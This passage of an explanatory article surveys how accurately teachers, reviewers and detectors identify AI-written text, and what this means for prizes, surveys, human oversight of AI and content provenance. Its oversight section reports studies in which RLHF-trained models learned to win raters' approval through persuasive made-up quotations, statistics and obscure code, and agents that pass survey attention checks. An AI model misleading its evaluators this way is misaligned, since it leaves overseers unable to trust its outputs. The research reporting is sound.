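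Both groups were overconfident. Their confidence scale ran from 50%, labelled as a guess, to 100%, so the ratings are easier to interpret than most. On average, the trainees were 77% confident and 49% accurate, and the experienced teachers were 80% confident and 55% accurate. Neither group was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. Experienced teachers were less sure when they called an essay AI, but their confidence in those verdicts was still about 76%, based on the paper's regression, and only 58% of the verdicts were right.

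Other groups of teachers did a little better. In a 2024 experiment by Waltzer, Pilegard and Heyman in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity*, 140 college instructors and 145 students read pairs of exam essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. The instructors picked out ChatGPT's essay 70% of the time and the students 60%. Under standard signal detection theory, 70% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single essays. *DEDICAITE*, a preprint about university teachers, cites a similar rate of 70% for medical and humanities scholars who knew student writing well.

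Ramos summarises two more studies. In one, by Fiedler and Döpke, 63 university lecturers judged extracts that resembled German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. In the other, 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of 17-year-olds and were right 49.9% of the time.

Participants in experiments like these know they are looking for AI text, but examiners in a real-life test at the University of Reading did not. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to answer online exams in five psychology modules. They submitted its answers unedited, which should have made them as easy as possible to detect. Some exams asked for four answers of up to 200 words and others for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers invented 33 students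 for the test, according to Scimex's *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*.

The markers failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions and graded them, on average, about half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. Similarly, when the experienced teachers in Fleckenstein's study believed a student had written ChatGPT's good essay, they rated it about 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than a good essay a student had actually written.

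The markers rarely flagged AI answers when nobody had asked them to look for any, which is how markers normally work. The 94% therefore doesn't measure how well they could have separated AI answers from human ones if they had been trying. Some may also have had doubts that they didn't report because they couldn't prove anything. The false alarm rate is uncertain too, because some of the real students may have used AI.

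### Admissions readers and peer reviewers

People who select applicants have produced some of the worst results and some of the best. Ramos reports that 17 members of a medical school's admissions committee were 56% accurate on personal statements, and that eight spine surgeons and fellows couldn't tell AI statements from applicants' own. Yet the two raters for a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%.

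Those two raters also agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They may have been exceptionally good judges, or the AI statements may have shared an obvious template. If there was a template, the raters could do much worse with AI statements that applicants had revised.

Peer reviewers also vary in accuracy. Ramos describes a study in which 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read whole manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time, so having plenty of text didn't help them much. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which reviewers recognised 68% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. That is a d′ of about 1.5, far better than the surgeons' result, but an early version of ChatGPT generated those abstracts in 2022.

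Across the seven studies of personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts in Ramos's review, judges distinguished AI documents from human ones with an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by the number of judges. In several studies, they also rated the AI documents more highly.

### How many accusations would be right?

Suppose a teacher reads 100 essays, 20 of them by AI, and accuses every student whose essay seems machine-made. Russell and colleagues tested non-expert readers, who judged 56.7% of AI texts and 51.7% of human texts to be AI-generated. A teacher with the same rates would correctly accuse about 11 students and wrongly accuse about 41, so about 21% of the accusations would be right, compared with 20% if the teacher chose students at random.

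In general, if b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate:

share of accusations that are right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this formula to several groups. Russell's experts appear twice because the researchers chose them partly for their scores on the first batch of articles.

| Judges | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accusations right if 20 of 100 essays are AI | Accusations right if 5 of 100 are AI |
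|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's non-experts | 56.7% | 51.7% | 21% | 5% |
| Fleckenstein's experienced teachers | 38% | 27% | 26% | 7% |
| Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers | 57% | 36% | 28% | 8% |
| Russell's experts, first batch | 92.7% | 3.3% | 88% | 60% |
| Russell's experts, later batches | 86% | 6% | 78% | 43% |

In a class where few students used AI, many of even an excellent reader's accusations would be false. If 5 of 100 essays were AI-written, an expert with the first-batch rates would catch four or five of them and also accuse about three honest students. For 95% of accusations to be right, a reader with the same hit rate would need a false alarm rate below about 1.2% if 20 of the 100 essays were AI-written, and below about 0.26% if 5 were.

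Small risks also add up over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays, each with a 3.3% chance of a false accusation, has a 49% chance of facing at least one. In practice, a few students whose natural style resembles AI prose would probably face most of the accusations, so their risk would be higher than 49% and everyone else's would be lower.

Teachers rarely know what share of their students' essays is AI-generated, and that share affects how skilled they seem at detecting AI use. If half the essays were AI-generated, Russell's non-experts would be right in 52% of their accusations, even though they could barely tell the two kinds of text apart. A teacher whose suspicions often prove correct may simply have many students who use AI.

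### Automatic detectors

An automatic text detector scores each passage, and the user or vendor sets a threshold above which a passage counts as AI. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more AI text through. In the University of Chicago working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on GPT-2 text. They used 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. The table gives the range of results across six kinds of writing.

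| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98–100% | 0–0.8% |
| OriginalityAI | 96–100% | 0–2.2% |
| GPTZero | 93–100% | 0–2.4% |
| RoBERTa | 49–99% | 31–78% |

A school that used RoBERTa would accuse large numbers of honest students, so the choice of detector matters a great deal. Jabarian and Imas suggest first setting the highest acceptable false alarm rate, which they call a policy cap, and then comparing how much AI text each detector catches within it. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without becoming much worse at recognising AI text.

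These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and kind of writing using the same passages on which they measured its errors. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and a teacher wouldn't know which to use. Pangram still made almost no errors on medium and long passages when the researchers set the thresholds in advance, but the six kinds of writing they tested did not include student essays.

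General-purpose AI models have since caught up with the specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models one document at a time and a plain instruction to judge who had written it, without examples or web access. The test set had 36,427 documents, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the specialised detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts known to be by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

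Language models have only recently become able to judge accurately who wrote a piece of prose. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 55% of the time in 2024, GPT-5.2 was right 75% of the time in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time in late 2026.

Zero false alarms in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, if 97% of AI texts were caught, more than 99% of accusations would be right even if only 5 essays in 100 were AI-generated. But the rate may be higher on new material. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and at that rate about 91% of accusations would be right. Nobody could confirm who wrote those articles, so some may have been AI-written.

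One of the paper's twelve authors works for Pangram Labs and another for Google DeepMind, so the team has some interest in the outcome. The test on recent news uses Pangram's labels as the correct answers, so it measures agreement between two detectors rather than accuracy. The main result is more reliable because it comes from texts of known origin.

Detectors are also much cheaper than expert readers. The panel of five in Russell's experiment cost $10 an article, whereas Desai and colleagues paid about 38 cents a document for Pangram and less than 3 cents for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. General-purpose models can also quote the passages behind a verdict, which gives an accused student something specific to answer. Different models mostly cited the same evidence but differed more on which piece had decided the verdict.

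Some researchers have argued that reliable detection is impossible in principle. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) cites a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that the difference between the distributions of human and AI text limits how well any detector can perform. This difference is measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If it is below 0.2, even the best possible detector will score a random AI text higher than a random human text less than 70% of the time.

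The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how different the two kinds of text are. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts with almost no false alarms only if the difference is at least about 0.97 for texts of the kind tested. The limit might matter if models learn to write exactly as people do, but it doesn't explain the errors detectors make in 2026.

### Edited and mixed text

Detectors are less dependable when a person and a model both contribute to a text. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas (its claims, events and organisation). Six leading commercial models classified the prose correctly in at least 95% of texts that were entirely human or entirely AI. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose, the six models identified the AI prose only 77% to 81% of the time.

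Part of this drop comes from the benchmark's definition of AI prose, which includes any human text that has passed through a model. In the lightest edits, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after more extensive changes, so the researchers left Pangram out of this comparison. Few teachers would want a detector to flag an essay in which software had corrected a handful of words. Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false alarms in education partly because it would let light corrections through.

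The opposite case, in which a student takes an argument from a chatbot and writes it up unaided, is harder to police. A detector that analyses only prose will classify such an essay as human, because the student did write the prose. When Desai and colleagues had models judge the ideas separately, Claude Fable 5.2 identified AI ideas in human prose 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. A specialised detector of AI ideas identified 68%.

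An institution needs to specify which uses of AI it forbids before it can interpret a detector's result. Copying a whole essay from a chatbot, asking one to polish a draft and asking one for an outline leave different traces, but a rule against "using AI" covers all three.

### Second-language writers

Early detectors were unfair to people writing in a second language. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes a 2023 Stanford study in which many detectors repeatedly misclassified non-native English writing as AI-generated. A likely reason is that some detectors of the time measured how predictable each word was to a language model, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to choose more predictable words.

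Newer detectors seem to have largely overcome this problem. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram, which didn't exist at the time of the Stanford research, have found no false alarms on non-native English writing. That evidence concerns one product, so a school with an older or cheaper detector can't rely on it. Desai's team also excluded text in other languages from their false alarm rates because they suspected some of it was machine-translated, so the near-zero figures apply only to English.

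Replacing detection software with a teacher's judgement wouldn't protect second-language writers. All the student essays in Fleckenstein's experiments were by such writers, and the experienced teachers attributed 27% of the essays to AI, rising to 37% for the good ones. The teachers expected AI to write well, so the students who had learned English best were most at risk.

### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

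A 2026 dispute over a literary prize shows how hard it can be to settle an accusation. On 12 May the British magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Within a week, readers were accusing him of using AI. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Nazir insisted the story was his own work.

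Detectors gave conflicting results. *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, in The Independent, reports that QuillBot's detector found a "zero percent likelihood" of machine authorship, while Pangram classified the text as AI-generated. Pangram's analysis cited a list of three smells as an example of a common AI pattern, which Russell's experts also looked for. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) reports that someone ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram, which flagged Nazir's story and two other writers' stories as involving at least some AI.

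*Granta* asked Claude whether the story was machine-generated. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), quoted the answer that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but added that this verdict might reflect AI bias. Many people mocked the magazine for asking a chatbot. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was "not naive, but just a few months early", since the models of late 2026 are good at this task. That is a reason to ask a newer model, but it doesn't show that Claude's answer in May was right. Claude also suggested that AI might have elaborated on a human core, and even the newer models are least reliable at judging mixed work of that kind.

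The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, decided not to use detectors. Its director-general explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026) that uploading the unpublished entries would raise problems of consent and ownership. Farook said the prize had to work on "the principle of trust" until a reliable method existed.

The foundation then spent a month interviewing the regional winners about how they had worked and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation was satisfied that AI had not been used to write the winning stories. Nazir went on to win the overall prize, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). There were 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short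 Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

The foundation had evidence that is unavailable to any detector. Drafts show how a story developed, and a writer who worked on the story can usually explain the choices in it. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because someone could fabricate drafts. It also disadvantages honest authors who overwrite a single document, since they would have little to show.

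A detector with a very low false alarm rate can still be wrong about a particular prizewinner. If a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of human-written texts, checking a million of them will lead to about 100 false accusations. The public will hear about the prominent cases but not about the texts that passed.

The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute in the autumn. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who denied using AI. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed his drafts for the prize's trustees. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, there were four drafts before the final version, representing up to 27 hours of work. The investigator found no evidence of AI use, and the trustees upheld the award.

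*The Atlantic* defended its report to NPR by saying that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human. This is some evidence that the software doesn't flag African fiction indiscriminately. But 25 stories are too few to show that it rarely flags human work by mistake, since zero false alarms in 25 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 11%.

NPR notes that all the authors accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, called the accusations racist. Bias could enter through the software or through people's choice of whom to check. Even if a detector made equally few errors on every group, writers from some countries would be accused more often if readers mainly used it on them. Testing the detector can't rule this out, but a prize could avoid it by checking every entry the same way.

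### Three approaches to policy

One approach is to use detectors as evidence. The strongest argument for this is that a good detector wrongly flags human work far less often than a typical teacher does. Farook accepts that detectors can be useful indicators, and the foundation has begun discussing with other organisations how literary prizes might use them. But the Authors Guild, which represents writers in the USA, warns against accusing a writer on a detector's result alone. According to Scarfe and colleagues, GPTZero's makers have said its results shouldn't be used to punish students.

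A flag from a well-tested detector is a good reason to look further, for example by asking for drafts or talking to the student about the essay. A teacher's hunch is a much weaker reason, since acting on hunches would bring many honest students under suspicion. Neither can settle a case of light editing, because the institution first has to decide how much editing it allows.

Teachers can also change the assessment so that authorship is less often in doubt. Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend adding oral exams to written work, and preventing access to AI during assessments where necessary. Both test what a student understands without requiring anyone to recognise machine-generated prose. But ten-minute oral exams for 100 students take almost 17 hours. Supervised exams also bring back problems that take-home exams had eased. Scarfe and colleagues mention that students with mental health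 conditions or responsibilities outside university benefit from working at home.

Marina and colleagues prefer to redesign assignments. They suggest weekly milestones, short tasks on a student's own observations and grades that reward personal progress. They also propose topics from recent news because models haven't learned about them, but this advice is already dated because chatbots can now search the web. Another suggestion is to collect samples of each student's writing in class and watch for later work that differs from them. The samples give teachers a useful comparison, but this method relies on teachers' ability to recognise authorship, and a student whose writing has improved could come under suspicion.

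The remaining approach is to stop policing authorship. Ramos argues that readers of personal statements should give weight only to facts they can verify about an applicant's experience and conduct, and none to polished prose. They would then have less reason to care who supplied the polish. Wealthier applicants have long paid for professional editing, so AI may reduce an existing unfairness.

This argument is much weaker for coursework. Marina and colleagues stress that students learn to think by writing, so an essay from a chatbot defeats the purpose of the assignment, however good it is. The argument is also weaker for fiction prizes, which exist to honour writers. A scientific manuscript is closer to a personal statement, because reviewers can check its data and reasoning whoever wrote the sentences.

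Peer reviews are a harder case. Pangram flagged 770 of the 1,559 recent reviews that Desai and colleagues collected from journals that publish them. An editor can check whether the criticisms in a review are correct, but asks a specialist for a review to get that person's judgement. The editor still gets that judgement if the reviewer only used a model to tidy up the wording, but not if the model also supplied the criticisms, which the editor could have got from it directly.

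## What follows for people who rate and oversee AI systems?

AI developers use people's judgments to train and test their models and to check the models' work. People who can't tell AI output from human work may still be able to oversee AI systems, because an overseer usually knows that a machine did the work and needs to judge whether it is correct or harmful. But the surface features that mislead people about who made something can also mislead them about how good it is.

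### How human judgments enter AI development

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, developers first collect people's ratings of a model's outputs. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the original model until the reward model scores its outputs highly. This is much cheaper than having people rate every output, but developers have still used millions of human preference judgments, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025).

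Some of these judgments come from volunteers on the public website Chatbot Arena, who type a request, see answers from two models and choose the better one. Nieman Lab reports that others come from contractors on platforms such as Outlier, who are paid by the hour to grade outputs for factual accuracy and grammar.

Developers also measure their models against people. A human baseline is people's score on a test also given to AI models, such as the adults' accuracy on Kim and colleagues' portraits. When a question has no objective answer, the majority opinion of several people often serves as the answer key. Once a model is in use, a person may review its work, for example by reading a program it wrote before running it.

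### From poor detection to poor oversight

The argument that poor detection leads to poor oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are poor at telling AI output from human work, and too confident in their verdicts.
2. AI developers rely on people to rate and review AI output.
3. People who can't recognise AI output can't judge whether it is good or safe.
4. Human ratings and reviews of AI output are therefore unreliable.

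The first premise is roughly true of untrained people and the second is true, but the third is weak. An accountant can find a mistake in accounts without knowing whether a colleague or a program prepared them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, both answers in every pair were correct, so marking them perfectly would not have helped anyone tell which was GPT-5's. Conversely, the clues that Russell's experts used to recognise AI articles don't show whether the facts in them are right.

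A weaker version of the third premise is more plausible. If people misjudge authorship because they rely on fluency, tone and other surface features, they may rely on the same features when they judge quality. To find out, researchers have to give people work of known quality and count their mistakes in rating it, because a detection score only measures how well people judge authorship.

### When it matters who answered

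Researchers run surveys and developers collect preference ratings to learn what people think and want. If respondents secretly have a chatbot answer for them, the results reflect the chatbot's responses instead, however sensible those are.

Some crowd workers were already using AI in 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise texts, and estimated from keystrokes and a trained classifier that 33% to 46% of the summaries involved AI. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gave a similar task to 168 people on Prolific, a platform designed for research. The classifier flagged about a third of their summaries. The rate was 55% among the 53% of workers who had copied and pasted text, and 9% among the rest. Summarising is slow for people and easy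 for chatbots, so these workers had more reason to cheat than people answering a few questions about their opinions.

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes whole surveys by itself. The program uses OpenAI's o4-mini to answer as an invented person with a fixed age, income and education. It keeps track of its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

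Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this shows only what such a program can do once somebody gives it a survey link. It would also have to open an account with a survey company, build up a believable history there and get past the company's checks. They add that people who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem with separate remedies. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

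Three newer studies looked for AI use on real platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in summer 2025 and flagged those who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) checked 5,200 respondents for autonomous agents, programs like Westwood's that act without a person. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) flagged anyone who failed any of five tests, such as by typing too evenly or obeying an instruction in invisible text.

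| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Gordon and colleagues | Autonomous agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% |

The percentages differ because the studies counted different things, but all three found by far the most AI use on MTurk. The 6% on Prolific may not include any agents, because when Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave the same tests to 211 people in person, 2.4% failed, which is not significantly different from 6%. Two of Gordon's team work for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), but Zhang's separate study also found a low rate there.

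*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study with a higher figure for Prolific. In that study, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy and paste for reasons unrelated to AI.

Suspected AI answers can change a survey's results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents approved of it significantly more than people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test. Careless respondents may cause part of such an effect. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users answered six of nine opinion questions differently, but a third of them also failed a simple comprehension question that chatbots answer easily. They may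 have pasted in AI text for the open questions and clicked at random on the rest.

The low rates outside MTurk may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that free software can now complete a survey for only the cost of a computer and electricity. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues are reassured that the only agent to evade all their tests cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. That loss would deter people who take surveys for the money, but not someone who wants to distort a political poll.

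Software can catch some AI-written answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Preference ratings are even harder to screen because a rating is usually a single click, with no prose to analyse.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to check whether raters are copying an AI model's answers. The developer has a model answer the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the method scores how much more often two raters' answers match on the same question than on different questions. A rater who copies the model gives the same answer throughout a group, so the two rates are equal and the score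 is about zero. A rater who responds to the questions themselves should agree with others more often on the same question.

The method did well against simulated cheaters who copied or guessed some of their answers, but it can't reliably detect someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the AI's. It also gives no credit to an honest rater who happens to agree with the AI every time. None of these studies measured how many of the ratings used to train AI models come from chatbots, and the contractors who supply many of those ratings may behave differently from survey respondents.

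The origin of a message also matters when a system needs a person's permission. Suppose an AI agent must wait for a manager's approval before it makes a payment. The word "approved" looks the same whether the manager, an impostor or another AI agent typed it, so skill at recognising AI prose would not help. A familiar voice on the phone could be a clone. It is safer to require the manager to log in and approve the payment there. Even a genuine approval shows only that the manager agreed to the payment, not that the manager checked it.

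### Judging by polish

Most people who rate AI output know that a machine produced it, but it can still impress them. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win human approval makes it more accurate or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

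The researchers trained the models with three rewards, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which. The 35 judges for the reading task were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the code. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it.

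| Task | Basis of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models became hardly any more accurate. With the first reward, people chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

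Before training, the reading model often supported wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or contradictory arguments. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its made-up quotations and statistics were more persuasive. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests. Faulty programs often passed all of these tests, even though the students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests than before the model was trained.

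When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding apparent correctness rather than from training itself.

The time limit probably made the effect on the reading task larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. That limit is fairly realistic for Chatbot Arena, where Wen and colleagues say users may spend only a minute, but not for careful expert review. The models were also small and are now several years old. A developer who can run a full set of tests on a program doesn't need to reward it for passing two, so the danger is greatest for work that nobody can check automatically.

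Later work supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, while evasive wording, empty rhetoric and unverified claims also became more common. However, it measured evaluators' satisfaction, not how many errors they missed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the idea to references. Someone has to look up the sources to tell whether an answer is well sourced or only looks that way, and the people who collect preference ratings usually skip that step because it is expensive.

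Literary prose has no correct answer to check against, so it is harder to say when a reader has made a mistake. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without being told which was which.

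| Readers | Question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences sound stronger than they were. For example, trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI passage for its style 74% of the time, but the odds ratio was 8.16.

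The more likely the detector Pangram rated a prompted passage to be machine-made, the less the trained readers liked it, while general readers didn't mind. Fine-tuning removed the signs that Pangram relied on, so Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. The trained readers' preference also reversed. Nobody asked the readers to say who had written each passage, so the trained readers may have disliked clichés, which were more common in the text that Pangram flagged.

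The study shows that the choice of raters can decide the result. A developer who trained a model on the general readers' choices would reward prose that trained readers rejected almost three times out of four. The reversal doesn't show that the trained readers were fooled. Preferring an AI passage isn't an error when the question is which passage is better, and the fine-tuned passages may have been better.

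### Designing better human evaluation

The most direct safeguard is to include some items with known answers, so the developer can see how often each rater approves faulty work. These items need to contain the subtle kinds of error that models make. Simple attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but Westwood's program passed nearly all of them. Developers should also try their checks on people they have met. Several of the 12 tests that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues started with were useless because more than 16% of the verified humans failed them.

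Known answers also make feedback possible. Telling the Czech readers whether they were right made their confident answers more accurate, but they were judging authorship, and nobody has shown that feedback also helps people judge quality. Money alone isn't enough, since Wen and colleagues paid people twice as much for a correct judgment of a reading question as for a wrong one, and the trained model still misled them.

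Asking raters how confident they are is useful only if they have a reason to answer honestly. In the programming task, a correct judgment made with 100% confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1, while an "unsure" answer earned $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked would make $5 on average by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. A developer who wants honest figures could pay raters based on the Brier score, because they would then earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe.

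Raters should be chosen for their skill at the judgment the developer needs. Frequent users of AI can be excellent at recognising its prose, but that doesn't qualify them to check a medical answer. Where there is no answer key, agreement between raters gives some guidance. Trained readers agreed about the quality of prompted passages with a kappa of 0.41, while general readers' kappa was 0.08, little better than chance. General readers' opinions still matter if the aim is to please the public, because a panel of experts alone would misrepresent what most people like. The recruiting platform also matters. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human respondents affected their data several times more than AI did.

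Many developers now give raters an AI assistant, which can help with questions that have a checkable answer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build a large preference dataset, people working with AI models produced better data than people working alone, especially on objective tasks.

When a task calls for interpretation, people who see an AI's suggestions can end up repeating its judgments instead of checking them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by an AI model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

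A majority of raters endorsed 40% of GPT-4's labels for the vaccination quotations when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Raters followed the suggestions even in the version that identified them as coming from AI. The number of quotations labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, enough to change what a health department would conclude about why people got vaccinated.

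Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority's labels as an answer key for GPT-4. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases. Some of the suggestions may have taught people to apply the themes more accurately, but a developer can't count the higher score as independent confirmation. For an independent check, raters have to record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

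Assistance also affects how well raters know their own accuracy. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people who made diagnostic decisions without support were the best calibrated. Those who had help with the judgment itself became overconfident, while those who also had help remembering the information became underconfident. A developer who records raters' confidence should therefore measure calibration separately for assisted and unassisted work.

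An AI assistant's confidence scores can help raters if they are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles along with AI advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved people's accuracy by 20%, but badly calibrated ones improved it by only 2%, because people accepted wrong advice when the score was high and rejected good advice when it was low. The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested on photographs were badly overconfident, so developers should check an assistant's confidence scores against known answers before showing the scores to raters.

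## What follows for labels, watermarks and provenance records?

Because people often fail to recognise AI content by looking or listening, companies and lawmakers increasingly want whoever generates it to mark it. Visible labels, watermarks and provenance records can all show where a file came from, but people still have to judge unmarked files for themselves.

### How each kind of mark works

A visible label is a notice such as "AI-generated" on or next to the content. The person who posts a picture may add one, or a platform may do so after finding a hidden mark in the file. People can read a label without special software, but they can also crop it out or copy the picture without it. Viewers usually can't check whether a label is accurate, so its reliability depends on whoever applied it.

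A watermark is a signal hidden in content. Google's SynthID adds one to pictures, sound and video when Google's AI tools generate or alter them. The changes are too slight for people to notice, but SynthID's detection software can find the pattern they form. The signal can survive copying and some editing because it is part of the content rather than a note attached to the file.

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. In one simple scheme, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the generator slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can count the favoured words. A human author would use them about 50% of the time. If the generator uses them 60% of the time, its 400-word essays will contain about 240 of them. Only about one human essay in 25,000 would contain at least that many by chance. A 25-word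 message from the generator will contain about 15, and one human message in five would contain at least that many. Rewriting also replaces favoured words with others, so this kind of watermark is weak evidence about short or heavily edited text.

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are called Content Credentials. They work as follows:

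1. A camera, editing program or AI generator lists facts about the file, such as which system produced it and when.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the content.
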